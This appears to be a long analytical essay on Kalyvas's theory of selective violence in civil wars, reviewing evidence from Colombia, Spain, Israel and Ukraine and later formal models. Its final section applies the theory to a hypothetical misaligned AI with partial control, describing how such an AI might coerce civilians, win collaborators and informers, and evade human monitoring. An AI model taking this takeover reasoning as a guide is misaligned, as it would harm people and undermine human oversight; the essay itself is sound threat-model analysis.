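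Killing in the city became more selective over time, as the model predicts. But according to Kalyvas, who reviewed the study, the paramilitaries also killed selectively in zone 4, the neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled. The incumbent should have no informers there. The guerrillas killed selectively where they had little control and where the two sides were close to parity.

Gonzalo Vargas found that the paramilitaries got most of their intelligence from former guerrillas rather than civilians. According to Andrés Vargas's separate study of the same city, *Guerra civil en Colombia* (2009), guerrillas began defecting to the paramilitaries after the FARC massacred members of a smaller guerrilla group, the EPL, in June 1999. The defectors brought lists of their old contacts. The paramilitaries had also been settling their own supporters in the city since about 1996. Some worked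 as shopkeepers and taxi drivers, jobs in which they could pick up information.

A former guerrilla escapes much of the danger that deters his former neighbours from informing. In the earlier illustration of the denunciation game, a villager informs if the risk of retaliation is below 0.33, and an incumbent supporter in zone 4 faces a risk of 0.99. Suppose a former guerrilla living under paramilitary protection faces a risk of 0.10. He then gains 33 − 10 = 23 from a denunciation that leads to a killing, so he informs. The game still describes his choice, but his risk now depends on where he lives rather than on who controls the neighbourhood he came from.

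This changes where an incumbent can find people to kill. The table reuses the earlier figures for the insurgents' helpers and for those whom local informers identify. Informing again stops when the incumbent's control, *c*, falls below 0.66. The table also adds outside lists that identify an invented 30 per cent of the helpers everywhere.

| Zone | *c* | Insurgents' helpers per 1,000 residents | Identified by local informers | Identified from outside lists |
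|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 250 | 188 | 75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 500 | 0 | 150 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 750 | 0 | 225 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 |

With lists from outside, the incumbent can identify most people in areas the insurgents rule, but it still has to reach them. Although the army had four bases in eastern Barrancabermeja, its soldiers could not leave them without a large operation. A naval intelligence network got around this by hiring gunmen who killed and fled.

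South Vietnam's government also obtained names from civilians in places where Kalyvas would expect them to stay silent. Douglass found that the government aimed its selective violence mainly at contested and partly rebel-held areas. To explain this, Douglass argued in an unpublished 2012 paper, which Kalyvas summarises, that a credible threat of random attack could make civilians talk. Communities that gave the government more information suffered more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence.

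In the denunciation game, such a threat makes silence risky too. At parity in the example, denouncing a neighbour lowers a villager's expected payoff by 44*p*, or 22 if *p* is 0.5. In that case, he will inform if doing so cuts his expected loss from shelling by more than 22. However, a tip from any of his neighbours would protect him just as well, so he may wait for somebody else to take the risk. The pattern Douglass found also has a simpler possible explanation, which does not require anyone to have informed out of fear of shelling. Where government patrols came more often, people may have found it easier to inform and commanders may have had less need to shell.

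Kalyvas suggests that detailed knowledge may also spread as a war goes on and territory changes hands, since people who once lived under one side end up under the other. He thinks cities may help it spread. Vietnam's hamlets were largely rural, so cities cannot be the whole explanation. Electronic surveillance would also weaken the link between territory and information.

The reliability of the results from Barrancabermeja depends on how the researchers measured control. Gonzalo Vargas classified neighbourhoods by the number of violent events. Andrés Vargas objects that a neighbourhood without violence might be under full control or might have no armed group in it. The method also risks building a relationship between control and violence into the data. Andrés Vargas used interviews, documents and press reports instead, but his measure is not fully independent of violence either. He inferred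 that the guerrillas dominated five of the city's seven districts in 1996 partly from the fact that their enemies had to flee after killing people.

### When indiscriminate killing works

On the night of 16 May 1998, paramilitaries went through several neighbourhoods that the ELN controlled. They killed eleven people and abducted twenty-five others, who disappeared. Andrés Vargas treats this massacre as the start of a contested period that lasted until December 2000. Kalyvas expects little selective or indiscriminate killing where control is evenly split, but deaths from the conflict during that period reached their highest level in nearly two decades of records.

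Much of the paramilitaries' violence in this period was indiscriminate, which should have driven people towards the guerrillas. Andrés Vargas argues that it did not, because the guerrillas could not protect anyone and were themselves a danger to residents. About a fifth of their attacks in 1997 used explosives in the middle of a city. Someone who helped the guerrillas was no safer than someone who refused. When the paramilitaries became more selective in 2000, they could offer people who obeyed them a better chance of staying alive.

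Kalyvas's theory allows for this, since it holds that indiscriminate violence backfires only if the rival can offer protection. His description of parity is the weak point, because his definition of zone 3 covers both neighbourhoods where each armed group can protect its supporters and neighbourhoods where both groups can enter and kill people but neither can keep anyone safe.

The evidence that the killing was indiscriminate is less precise than the argument. Andrés Vargas used 1,602 homicide records from 1996 to 2000, which another researcher compiled from police and autopsy files. He counted a killing as selective if the victim had up to three bullet wounds with at least one in the head, or four or more with at least half in the head. This test identifies shootings at close range, but a gunman can also shoot a randomly chosen person that way. Vargas acknowledges that the records also include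 ordinary murders.

### Rivals of unequal strength

Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi tested the model on Israel, the West Bank and Gaza from 1987 to 2005. When they combined the violence of all sides, the results fitted the model, because selective violence was more frequent and more intense in areas of dominant but incomplete control. When they examined each side separately, Palestinian violence still fitted, but Israel used selective violence more often where Palestinians had greater control. Kalyvas adds that areas of mixed control had moderate levels of selective violence, mostly by Israel.

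Figures that combine both sides' killings can match the theory's predictions even when it is wrong about which side kills where. Suppose the theory predicts ten killings by the incumbent in zone 2 and ten by the insurgents in zone 4. If the incumbent instead kills ten people in zone 4 and the insurgents kill ten in zone 2, the total for each zone still matches the prediction. A researcher therefore has to know which side killed each victim to test Hypothesis 4.

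Bhavnani and his co-authors attribute the Israeli pattern to an imbalance of power. Kalyvas's model assumes two rivals of roughly comparable strength, but Israel was far stronger than the Palestinian factions and had better information. The Palestinian side was also split between Fatah and Hamas. The researchers therefore built a computer simulation with three actors of unequal strength. In the simulation, the strongest actor concentrated its selective violence where the weaker ones had control, and the weaker actors used less selective violence because they were less able to get civilians to collaborate. In areas where control was evenly divided among the three, there was little selective violence, and the strongest actor committed most of it.

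Data for 2006 to 2008 were consistent with these predictions. This was a better test than refitting the old figures because the data did not overlap with the period that had produced the anomaly. But they came from the same conflict, so they cannot show whether the revised model works for other strong states facing weak rivals.

The split between Fatah and Hamas may matter less than the imbalance. Kalyvas observes that a war with many armed groups can still have only two in any one place. Greater strength need not mean more killing. *Military empowerment and civilian targeting in civil war* (2009), which uses data from Colombia, distinguishes two opposite effects of strengthening one group. The group becomes more lethal, but more civilians side with it, which leaves it fewer enemy supporters to kill. The second effect should be weak if most civilians would refuse to side with the group however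 strong it became.

### Killing for other purposes

By December 2000 the paramilitaries were the dominant force in Barrancabermeja. They took over houses on street corners and at the entrances to neighbourhoods, from which they could watch people come and go. According to figures that Andrés Vargas reports, they were responsible for 13 forced disappearances in 2000, 73 in 2001, 26 in 2002 and 59 in 2003.

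The jump in 2001 fits the model, which predicts selective violence by an incumbent that has become dominant. The figure for 2003 is harder to explain because guerrilla violence had almost ceased by early 2002, so residents had little chance to help the guerrillas. Andrés Vargas concludes that the paramilitaries were now trying to control much more than collaboration with the enemy. They issued rules of public behaviour and punished people who broke them. They also attacked unions and human rights organisations, though he calls the evidence on this preliminary. Some of those attacks could fit the theory if the paramilitaries believed the organisations were helping the guerrillas.

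Gonzalo Vargas gives other reasons for the excess killing in areas the paramilitaries held. In Kalyvas's summary, the paramilitaries sold stolen petrol, ran a protection racket and carried out "social cleansing", the killing of people they considered undesirable. The guerrillas killed less but relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, which are not included in homicide counts.

Profit explains much less across the wider region. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining violence against civilians*, Gonzalo Vargas (2010) studied an outbreak of violence in the Middle Magdalena Valley that killed nearly 2,000 civilians and displaced more than 110,000 people. He found no evidence that economic motives had contributed significantly. In *Explaining violence against civilians in the Middle Magdalena Valley, Colombia (1996-2004)*, he compared 43 municipalities and found that killings were more likely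 in areas of conflict than in areas rich in resources, including coca. Each side was more likely to kill where its enemy had previously been active.

These regional results do not rule out rackets as a reason for some killings in the city, because comparing where people died across municipalities cannot establish why gunmen killed a particular petrol trader. The motives also overlap. Andrés Vargas notes that the stolen petrol paid for local loyalties, and Dufort (2014), in *The Dual Function of Violence in Civil Wars*, argues that violence in Colombia served both to extract resources and to increase control.

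Gonzalo Vargas also concluded from interviews and visits that civilians had no major role in choosing victims. This is weak evidence on its own, because people rarely admit to denouncing a neighbour, but it agrees with his finding that former guerrillas supplied the names in Barrancabermeja.

### Do all armed groups kill in the same way?

In Kalyvas's model, every armed group has the same reasons to kill, so two groups with equal control should behave alike. Jeremy Weinstein argues that such groups differ because they attract different recruits. In his account, rich groups draw opportunists, who abuse civilians, while poor groups have to rely on people committed to a cause, who show more restraint. Weinstein and Macartan Humphreys found support for a version of this argument in Sierra Leone. Amelia Hoover, who studied El Salvador, put more weight on ideology and on how each group trained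 and educated its members.

Leaders may also matter. Bautista (2024) proposes that the personal values of Colombian paramilitary commanders help explain how they governed. On this view, a commander who cares about reciprocity will provide public goods in exchange for support and use violence against people who give nothing back. Barrancabermeja may be an example, since the killing there became more selective in 2000 after Julián Bolívar replaced Camilo Morantes as paramilitary commander. Bolívar said his predecessor had killed anyone who "smelled" of the guerrillas, whereas he wanted to win such people over.

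The violence may have changed for reasons other than the two commanders' values. Andrés Vargas thinks the earlier terror had served its purpose by the time the command changed, so Morantes might have changed course too. Former guerrillas had also begun supplying names the year before, which made selective killing easier for any commander.

### Killing behind the front lines in Spain

In La Cerdanya, a district of northern Catalonia that the Republicans held for almost all of the Spanish Civil War, the number of killings varied widely from place to place. Differences between armed groups cannot explain this variation, because a single anarchist militia under one leader patrolled the district between July 1936 and May 1937. The militia executed more than thirty people in Puigcerdà, the main town, but only three in Bellver, the second-largest place. It killed four people in Das, a village of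 200 inhabitants, and nobody in Llívia, which was about the same size and distance from Puigcerdà.

There was no fighting in the district, and the Nationalist army was far away. Under the five-zone model, the district was in full control, where Kalyvas expects hardly any killing. Balcells, in *Rivalry and Revenge*, attributes the differences in killing to prewar politics. In the February 1936 election, the Left won narrowly in Puigcerdà but was much more dominant in Bellver. Balcells argues that local politicians were thinking about who would govern after the war, and had most to gain from killing opponents where the two camps were evenly matched.

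An invented village of 200 voters illustrates the incentive. If 96 support the Left and 104 the Right, killing nine right-wing voters would give the Left a majority. If 50 support the Left and 150 the Right, the Left would need 101 deaths to gain a majority. If 150 support the Left and 50 the Right, the Left already has one. Real killers could also weaken a party by murdering its leaders or frightening its voters, so they would not need to kill this many people.

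In a wider set of Spanish localities, Balcells found that the first round of killings was worse where the prewar vote had been nearly even. Kalyvas reports that later rounds were more closely related to the course of the war than to the prewar vote, and were worst where the first round had been worst. Balcells attributes this to revenge. When the Nationalists conquered a place, people whose relatives had been killed helped them find those responsible.

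Balcells found the most early killing in places where votes had been evenly split but one side had military control. Her result does not contradict Kalyvas's prediction, which is for villages that both armies can enter, but it shows that full control is not enough to prevent killing. In massacres such as those at Fuenmayor and La Campana, the militia did not need to find the enemy's secret helpers, because prewar politics had made people's loyalties public.

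Neighbours still affected who died. In Puigcerdà, residents told the militia where to find right-wingers, and members of the local council arrested some of them. In Bellver, the local authorities confronted the anarchists and limited what they could do. This resembles the veto that local committees exercised in Greek villages, though the reasons were different.

Kalyvas can fairly reply that Spain falls outside his theory, which covers only irregular wars. But that limit excludes many wars, since Balcells writes in *Dynamics of Violence in Conventional Civil Wars* that civil wars between regular armies are much more common than people think. Her own explanation is also limited, because it requires strong political mobilisation before the war. An irregular war that followed years of close elections would test both theories in the same villages. If Balcells is right about such a war, villages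 under full control should have more killing where the vote was close, which Kalyvas gives no reason to expect.

### Killing by groups that are losing ground

Kalyvas's predictions depend on how much control a group has at a given time. Jennifer Ziemke used detailed data from Angola to argue that it also matters whether the group is gaining or losing control. According to Kalyvas, she found that groups abused civilians more when they were losing control, and explained this as an attempt to frighten people out of defecting en masse. Kalyvas had made a similar observation about Algeria.

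A retreating group might turn harsher to make up for a lower chance of catching defectors. In the earlier example, the ordinary person gains 20 from defecting and does so once the chance of being caught falls below 17 per cent. If a retreat lowers that chance to 10 per cent, the group has to raise the loss from being caught from 100 to more than 180 to keep the person obedient. A group that already kills defectors can go further only by harming their families or destroying their homes, so its violence may also become less selective.

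But a retreat also changes the level of control, so the original model already predicts some of the same violence. When insurgents lose full control of a village but remain dominant, the village moves from zone 5 to zone 4, where Kalyvas expects them to kill more. To isolate the effect of losing ground, a researcher would have to compare villages that are now in the same zone but reached it from opposite directions. If Ziemke is right, insurgents should kill more in a zone 4 village that they fully controlled last year than in one where they had only parity.

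Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman argue instead that losing rebels attack civilians to damage the government politically and militarily, because people will blame it for failing to protect them. Kalyvas notes that fear of mass defection predicts violence in the same circumstances. The identity of the victims might help distinguish the two explanations. Rebels who fear defection should attack people they still partly govern, while rebels who want to embarrass the government should prefer to attack people it claims to protect.

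One group's withdrawal can also lead others to kill. Juan Vargas (2022), in *Selective Civilian Targeting*, reports that the FARC's permanent ceasefire of 2014 led to a surge in attacks on community leaders in its former strongholds. Armed groups outside the peace process carried out the attacks to consolidate their dominance. This fits Kalyvas's prediction for a group with dominant but incomplete control. But the attacks were worse in places with recent land conflicts, which suggests that the value of a place also affected how much violence groups used to secure it.

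### How many assumptions can the theory give up?

Kalyvas treats the departures as reasons to refine the baseline model. He would relax the assumptions that information comes mainly from local denunciations, that only two sides compete in any one place, that rival groups are alike, and that violence serves only to deter defection. The revised model should yield new, testable predictions. He prefers this approach to having every paper produce its own theory.

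Two of these changes are enough to remove the basis for all four hypotheses about the zones. If armed groups can get names from outside a village, they can kill selectively where control is evenly split or their rival is stronger, which undermines Hypotheses 3, 4 and 5. If they also kill for profit or to enforce rules of conduct, they have reason to kill where they have full control, which undermines Hypothesis 2. Only the prediction that violence becomes more selective over time would remain.

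A researcher who chose among these exceptions after seeing the data could reconcile almost any distribution of selective killings with the theory. They could attribute incumbent killings in zone 1 to army rackets, killings in zone 2 to neighbours who informed, and killings in zone 4 to lists supplied by former insurgents.

Researchers can avoid this by measuring the exceptional condition separately from the killings. In Barrancabermeja, for example, they could find out when guerrillas from each neighbourhood changed sides. If the lists explain the paramilitaries' killings in guerrilla territory, the killings should begin after a member of the local guerrilla network changed sides, and many of the victims should be his former contacts. It would count against the explanation if selective killings were equally frequent in neighbourhoods where no guerrilla had changed sides.

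## Do other formal models reach the same prediction?

Two later formal models keep much of Kalyvas's reasoning about control and information, but each drops one of his assumptions and predicts a different pattern of killing. In one, armed groups bargain over who holds a village. In the other, civilians may side with whichever group hurts them most.

### The simplifications Kalyvas admits

Kalyvas takes the starting distribution of control as given and leaves out military decisions about where to send troops. He assumes armed groups want to deter defection and don't care about earning goodwill for later, when they may have to govern. He also assumes only two groups compete in any one place. He defends the model as a baseline for judging real cases and invites others to model the military side of the war.

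Kalyvas assumes that civilians judge risk well, although he cites psychological experiments in which people judge it badly. He asked several Greeks why anyone would denounce a neighbour if there was even a small chance of dying for it. They pointed to the way local people drove, knowing that they might have an accident. Treating a small risk as zero hardly affects the theory, because it only makes people more willing to inform in zone 2, where Kalyvas already expects them to. Misjudging a large risk matters more. In the earlier illustration of the denunciation game, a villager at parity stays silent because his risk of retaliation is 0.77, but he would inform if he thought it was 0.3.

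The civilians in Kalyvas's model also expect whichever side controls their area now to stay in control. In 1984 RENAMO insurgents told a meeting in a Mozambican village that the government would never come back. Kalyvas thinks people are likely to believe such claims early in a war, when they have no experience to judge them by.

### A shorter version of the game

In their 2025 discussion paper, Kikuta and colleagues first reduce Kalyvas's theory to a game between an armed group and a civilian who favours its rival. The group's control, *α*, runs from 0 to 1. The civilian decides whether to pass information to the rival. If he does, the group learns of the leak and picks a suspect, who is the real defector with probability *α*. The group must then kill or release the suspect without knowing whether it has the right person.

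- If the group kills the defector, it stops the leak, and the defector's payoff is −1.
- If it releases the suspect, the leak costs the group *s*, and the defector gains *g*.
- If it kills an innocent person, the leak still costs it *s*, the backlash costs it a further *m*, and the defector gains *g*.

The group loses *s* if it releases the suspect and expects to lose (1 − *α*)(*s* + *m*) if it kills, so it kills when *α* is above *m*/(*s* + *m*). The civilian defects when *α* is at most *g*/(1 + *g*), which is Kalyvas's threshold for defection with the loss from being caught set at 1. Killing occurs only between these two levels of control. Below the lower level, the group would probably kill the wrong person, and above the higher one, the threat alone deters defection.

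This game reproduces killing at intermediate control, but it does not guarantee calm at parity. Kikuta and colleagues illustrate their results with *s* = 0.4 and *g* = 2. If *m* is 0.25, the group kills when its control is between 0.38 and 0.67, so two groups with these values would both kill at parity (0.5). If *m* is 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.56 and 0.67, and parity is calm. In general, parity is sure to be calm only if killing an innocent person harms the group at least as much as the leak does. Killing by the stronger side also requires *g* to be above 1, which means that the defector values helping the rival more than his own life. Kalyvas expects such people to be a small minority. Without them, any killing in this game would come from the weaker side.

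The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions about information. In the shorter game, the group's accuracy declines in step with its control. In Kalyvas's theory, neighbours stop informing before control falls to parity, so the group has no names to act on.

### Bargaining over the village

Armed groups often settle who controls a place without fighting. Kikuta and colleagues cite data from Africa in which 34 per cent of transfers of territory were non-violent. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, a government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night. Both sides followed certain rules as long as it suited them.

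To allow for such deals, Kikuta and colleagues add a stage based on the political scientist James Fearon's model of war as a failure of bargaining. A rival arrives in the group's territory, and the group offers to share control. If the rival refuses, they fight, both suffer losses, and the winner takes full control. The game of informing and killing then follows at the resulting level of control, except that the rival now gains whatever the group loses from a leak. Both sides know all the odds and potential losses.

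In Fearon's model, two sides with this much knowledge would normally find a deal that both preferred to fighting. Here, a deal can itself lead to violence, because people may defect when the groups share a village, and a group may kill them for it. A group much stronger than its rival keeps nearly all the control, which deters defection. A much weaker group concedes nearly everything or risks a battle, and doesn't kill because it can't identify defectors. Evenly matched groups face a difficult choice between sharing control and fighting.

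Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and would lose 0.1 by fighting, with *s* and *g* as before. The rival will then concede a control level of at most 0.57. The group's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Cost of killing an innocent person, *m* | Share control and kill | Fight | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 | Share and kill |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.20 | Fight |

The group shares control if the two sides' combined battle costs, here 0.20, are at least equal to the expected cost of killing innocent people. That expected cost is 0.43*m*, or 0.11 in the first row and 0.21 in the second. The rival's battle cost counts because it makes the rival accept a worse deal.

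Kikuta and colleagues conclude that intermediate control does not necessarily lead to violence against civilians. In their model, evenly matched groups either fight each other or make a deal, and a deal between them always leads to the killing of civilians. They infer that sanctions against killing civilians could cause more battles, and that a ceasefire could cause more such killing. The attacks on Colombian community leaders after the FARC's ceasefire are consistent with the second inference.

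Their main example is Sri Lanka. In 2002 the government signed a ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers, a separatist insurgent group, that allowed the Tigers' members into government-held areas. A gardener in the capital helped them kill the foreign minister in August 2005. The government responded to such attacks by arresting Tamils en masse, including ninety-seven after a suicide bombing by one woman, but the attacks increased. The government returned to full-scale war in 2006 and won in 2009.

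The case illustrates how shared control can become burdensome enough to make a government fight, but it is weak evidence about killing, because mass arrests do not count as violence in Kalyvas's theory. The Tigers had also suffered a split and the Indian Ocean tsunami in 2004, so the government may have fought because it saw a chance to win. Kikuta and colleagues accept that this influenced the decision, but note that the government waited nearly two years after those events. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out the killing of civilians during battles.

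### How bargaining could bias the evidence

If groups accept dominant but incomplete control mainly where killing works well, a comparison of villages will exaggerate the effect of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that killing works well in 100 villages and badly in another 100, and that dominant but incomplete control raises the chance of a killing by 10 percentage points in both kinds of village. Groups accept such control in 80 of the first 100 villages and 20 of the second, and fight for full control in the rest.

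| | Villages under incomplete control | Of these, with a killing | Villages under full control | Of these, with a killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing works well | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Killing works badly | 20 | 3 (15%) | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| All villages | 100 | 27 (27%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that incomplete control raises the chance of a killing by 19 percentage points, almost twice the true effect. Comparing villages within each of the upper rows gives the right answer, but it requires knowing how well killing works in each village.

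Kikuta and colleagues had no such measure for Vietnam, so they reanalysed Kalyvas and Kocher's data on 12,532 hamlets to see how strong a hidden influence would have to be to undermine the result. If the influence were as closely related to Vietcong killing as contested control was, they could no longer say with confidence that killing peaked where the Vietcong were dominant but not in full control. They think an influence that strong is a real possibility. Because they assumed the influence rather than detecting it, their analysis leaves the original finding uncertain but does not refute it.

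### Do civilians side with the group that hurts them most?

Zhukov (2013), in *An Epidemic Model of Violence and Public Support in Civil War*, keeps control fixed and changes how civilians respond to violence. Civilians want to avoid harm, and they can "balance", siding against whichever group does them more harm, or "bandwagon", siding with it. The government and the insurgents each choose a low or high level of punishment, aiming for the largest share of active supporters.

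In this model, each side tries to punish only the other side's supporters, but its accuracy depends on how much control it has. If the government has 0.75 of the control, three-quarters of its punishment falls on insurgent supporters and the rest on neutral civilians. The insurgents have the other 0.25, so only a quarter of their punishment falls on government supporters. Supporters recruit neutral civilians through contact, much as an infection spreads. The side whose supporters each recruit more people on average eventually has all the active supporters.

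If both sides punish heavily in this example, the government harms neutral civilians at a rate of 0.25 and the insurgents harm them at a rate of 0.75. Balancing civilians therefore join the government three times as readily, and the government wins. Bandwagoning civilians join the insurgents three times as readily, and the insurgents win because they are inaccurate. Their victory is narrow because they also lose more supporters to the government's accurate punishment. If the ordinary death rate is 0.01, an insurgent supporter recruits less than 3 per cent more people than a government supporter. With no ordinary deaths, the two sides would tie.

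What the armed groups know about civilians determines the outcome. If the groups can see that civilians will balance, they benefit from restraint, which is why civilians choose to balance. Both sides then keep punishment low at parity and under incomplete control. If the groups cannot see what civilians will do, heavy punishment can occur, and which side inflicts it depends on territorial control.

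| Government's control | Selective violence in Kalyvas's theory | Punishment in Zhukov's model if civilians may bandwagon |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Neither side | Heavy on both sides |
| Dominant | Mainly the government | Heavy by the insurgents, and sometimes by the government |
| Full | Almost none | Heavy by the insurgents, and sometimes by the government |

A government with full control may also punish heavily when civilians balance, because all its punishment falls on insurgent supporters and does not reduce its support.

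Zhukov also simulated fifty civilians, fifty insurgents and fifty government agents who copied strategies that had worked for others. At parity, both armed groups soon settled on low punishment. While punishment stayed low, balancing gave civilians no extra benefit, so some drifted into bandwagoning. After about 2,500 rounds, the armed groups began to benefit from escalation, and heavy punishment by both sides could then last for thousands of rounds. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harm to civilians was 0.46 at parity, 0.24 under dominant government control and 0.10 under full government control.

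### Which assumptions cause the disagreement?

Zhukov attributes his different results to dropping Kalyvas's assumption that civilians always balance. Bandwagoning explains why the weaker side escalates, but two other assumptions also affect his results. At parity, Zhukov's armed groups can always punish suspects, and half of their punishment reaches the right people. Kalyvas's groups get no names from informers at parity. If Zhukov's accuracy fell sharply when neighbours stopped informing, a group at parity could still kill many people, but hardly any of the killing would be selective.

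Under full control, the government in this model gets the same payoff whether or not it punishes, because the model assigns punishment no cost. Even a small expense, such as paying the police, would make it prefer restraint. Kalyvas gives another reason for restraint, which is that almost nobody is left to deter.

The two theories also differ over what civilians gain by obeying. In Kalyvas's theory, someone who stops helping the rival lowers their own chance of being killed. In Zhukov's model, balancing and bandwagoning civilians bear the same costs at any given level of violence, and their choices affect their safety only by changing what the armed groups do. *Popular Support, Violence, and Territorial Control in Civil War* (Rueda 2017) is closer to Kalyvas's theory. In its model, superior force secures full cooperation only if people also expect to be punished for helping the enemy.

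### The insurgency in western Ukraine

Zhukov compared his predictions with 7,132 events from Soviet secret police records of the war against Ukrainian nationalist insurgents between 1943 and 1950. He divided the war into parity in 1943, dominant Soviet control from 1944 to 1947, and full Soviet control from 1948 to 1950.

In 1943 both sides generally used little selective violence, which fits both Kalyvas's theory and Zhukov's model. In the second period the insurgents used more of it than the Soviets, and 74 per cent of insurgent attacks were on civilians. This seems to contradict Kalyvas, who expects the dominant side to do most of the selective killing. But the periods describe the whole region, and control varied within it. Some district administrations had no courts and fewer than half of their essential staff. Insurgents may have dominated many villages there, in which case Kalyvas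 would expect them to do most of the selective killing. The insurgents also targeted policemen and Communist youth members, whom they could often have identified without informers.

Soviet punishment increased as control became complete, as Zhukov expected. Much of it was deportation, including that of 26,644 families in autumn 1947 alone. Deportations don't contradict Kalyvas, because his prediction for full control is about killing.

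In March 1946 a Soviet report described residents refusing to feed insurgents and beginning to help soldiers find them. Zhukov interprets this as a change from bandwagoning to balancing. Under Kalyvas's theory, the cause would be growing Soviet control, which made helping the Soviets safer. Records of Soviet troops and officials in each village might show which explanation is better. Kalyvas's would be more convincing if cooperation rose only where the Soviet presence had grown, and Zhukov's if it rose after insurgent killings where that presence had not changed.

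### What evidence would separate the models?

The bargaining model differs most from Kalyvas's theory in its account of evenly matched groups. To test this account, researchers would need a measure of how well killing works that does not depend on how much killing occurs, such as whether a group's foreign backers punish it for killing civilians. If the bargaining model is right, groups with more to lose from killing civilians should fight more battles over contested places and share fewer of those places.

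Another approach is to find changes in control that had nothing to do with how well killing works, such as when a garrison leaves to meet an emergency elsewhere. Kikuta and colleagues recommend this for measuring the effect of control, but note that it may not show which model is right. They also warn against using a factor such as the distance to a country that sponsors the rebels, because distance may affect the rebels' strength as well as their control. Strength changes the deals available to both sides and therefore how well killing works.

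The most useful evidence for testing Zhukov's model would be the same record of tips needed to test whether civilians stay silent at parity, with a date for each tip. After one side kills, civilians who balance should give more information to its rival, while those who bandwagon should give more to the killers. If both sides killed at parity without receiving tips, a smooth decline in accuracy would describe the war better than Kalyvas's claim that the two sides suddenly stop receiving names.

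### What if people expect control to change?

In both models, people choose under a settled level of control, so neither model includes the effect of a villager's expectations about future control on informing. In one Greek village, a Communist guerrilla had a man tried by a "popular court" and beat him. A Communist villager objected, "You are leaving but we have to stay here." Kalyvas also recognises elsewhere in his book that people look ahead and prefer to back the likely winner.

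In the earlier example, a supporter of the incumbent in zone 2 fell silent once he saw more than about a 22 per cent chance that the insurgents would become the stronger side. The same calculation works for other changes of control. Let *q*₀ be the risk of retaliation under present control, *q*₁ the risk after a change, and *h* the chance that control changes before the victim's family can retaliate. The overall risk is then

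(1 − *h*)*q*₀ + *hq*₁,

and the table shows when it crosses the threshold of 0.33 for the incumbent's supporter.

| Present zone | Possible future zone | *q*₀ | *q*₁ | Effect on the villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Falls silent if *h* is above 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.77 | Falls silent if *h* is above 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.01 | Starts to inform if *h* is above 58% |

Two villages in zone 2 may therefore give the army very different numbers of names if people in one expect the garrison to leave. With fewer names, the army's violence could become less selective just when it most wants to prevent defection. Ziemke's evidence that groups in Angola abused civilians more while losing control is consistent with this, but it does not show that informers had stopped talking.

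Hope should have a weaker effect than fear. A villager at parity who expects his side to win remains in danger until it does, and that expectation won't protect him if his enemy's family can retaliate at once. He can also wait to inform until his side has full control. If he puts the chance of a takeover at 80 per cent, waiting is worth about 26 to him and informing now about 17, assuming that his organisation acts on the name in either case and that his enemy doesn't escape while he waits.

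Denunciations should therefore cluster soon after a takeover, when informing has become safe and accusations of having helped the rival are still plausible.

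## What does the model predict for an AI with partial control?

Kalyvas wrote about wars between people, so anything his theory implies about an AI is an inference, not a finding. The question arises because some writers think a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might gain power slowly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a possible struggle for control between humans and rogue AIs, which could be long because power takes time to accrue.

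An AI has partial control when it can reward, punish and protect people in some places while human authorities still can too. The theory is more informative about places both sides can reach than about places where one rules alone.

### Research on AI and civil war

No published work seems to apply Kalyvas's theory to an AI takeover or to the people who might side with a misaligned AI. Gruetzemacher (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026) observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

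The closest work, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with humanity's. He argues that the two sides could easily disagree about who would win. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could also make any deal untrustworthy, because the AI could demand better terms later. He mostly treats AI and humanity as two parties, but he also considers civil wars within existing states, where they might relate like two ethnic groups. AI systems might then fight as guerrillas, and he thinks weak states would be a special concern.

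Kalyvas's work on ethnic defection gives some reason to doubt that nearly all humans would take the human side, even though the comparison with ethnic groups could suggest it. Where people live might matter more than what they think of AI. Goldstein's bargaining model explains why a war might start, but not how civilians would behave during one.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) discusses human "collaborationists" but uses the word as a moral criticism, for example of AI specialists who make large amounts of money by working to replace other people's livelihoods. Kalyvas's neutral use of the term would also cover a frightened shopkeeper who did what an AI demanded while hoping it would lose.

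*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "robot insurgency" exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played senior US security officials facing a massive cyberattack. About a week after the attack, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They had an identification problem, but it concerned the enemy itself rather than its helpers.

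The exercise also raised the problem that the government would have limited ability to monitor the AI's behaviour and would need information from the owners and operators of affected networks. These owners and operators would be much like villagers who know where guerrillas are hiding. If Kalyvas's theory applies to this case, they would report what they knew only where the authorities could protect them from retaliation.

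### The baseline prediction

In this application of the five zones, the human authorities are the incumbent and the AI is the insurgent. The baseline assumes that the AI wants people's cooperation, relies mainly on other people to learn who is helping the authorities, and can protect its own helpers where it is dominant.

| Zone | Who controls it | Help from civilians | Who uses targeted coercion |
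|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human authorities, fully | Nearly everyone helps the authorities | Almost nobody |
| 2 | Human authorities dominant | Most help the authorities openly, and committed supporters of the AI help it in secret | Mainly the authorities |
| 3 | Parity | Many secretly help both sides, but few inform | Neither side |
| 4 | AI dominant | Most help the AI openly, and its committed opponents secretly help the authorities | Mainly the AI |
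| 5 | AI, fully | Nearly everyone helps the AI | Almost nobody |

If people openly helped the AI in zones 4 and 5, that would be weak evidence that they wanted it to win, just as the rice farmer's attendance at a Vietcong rally was weak evidence of his politics. A lack of coercion in zone 5 would not be evidence of consent, because the AI would have few opponents left to deter there.

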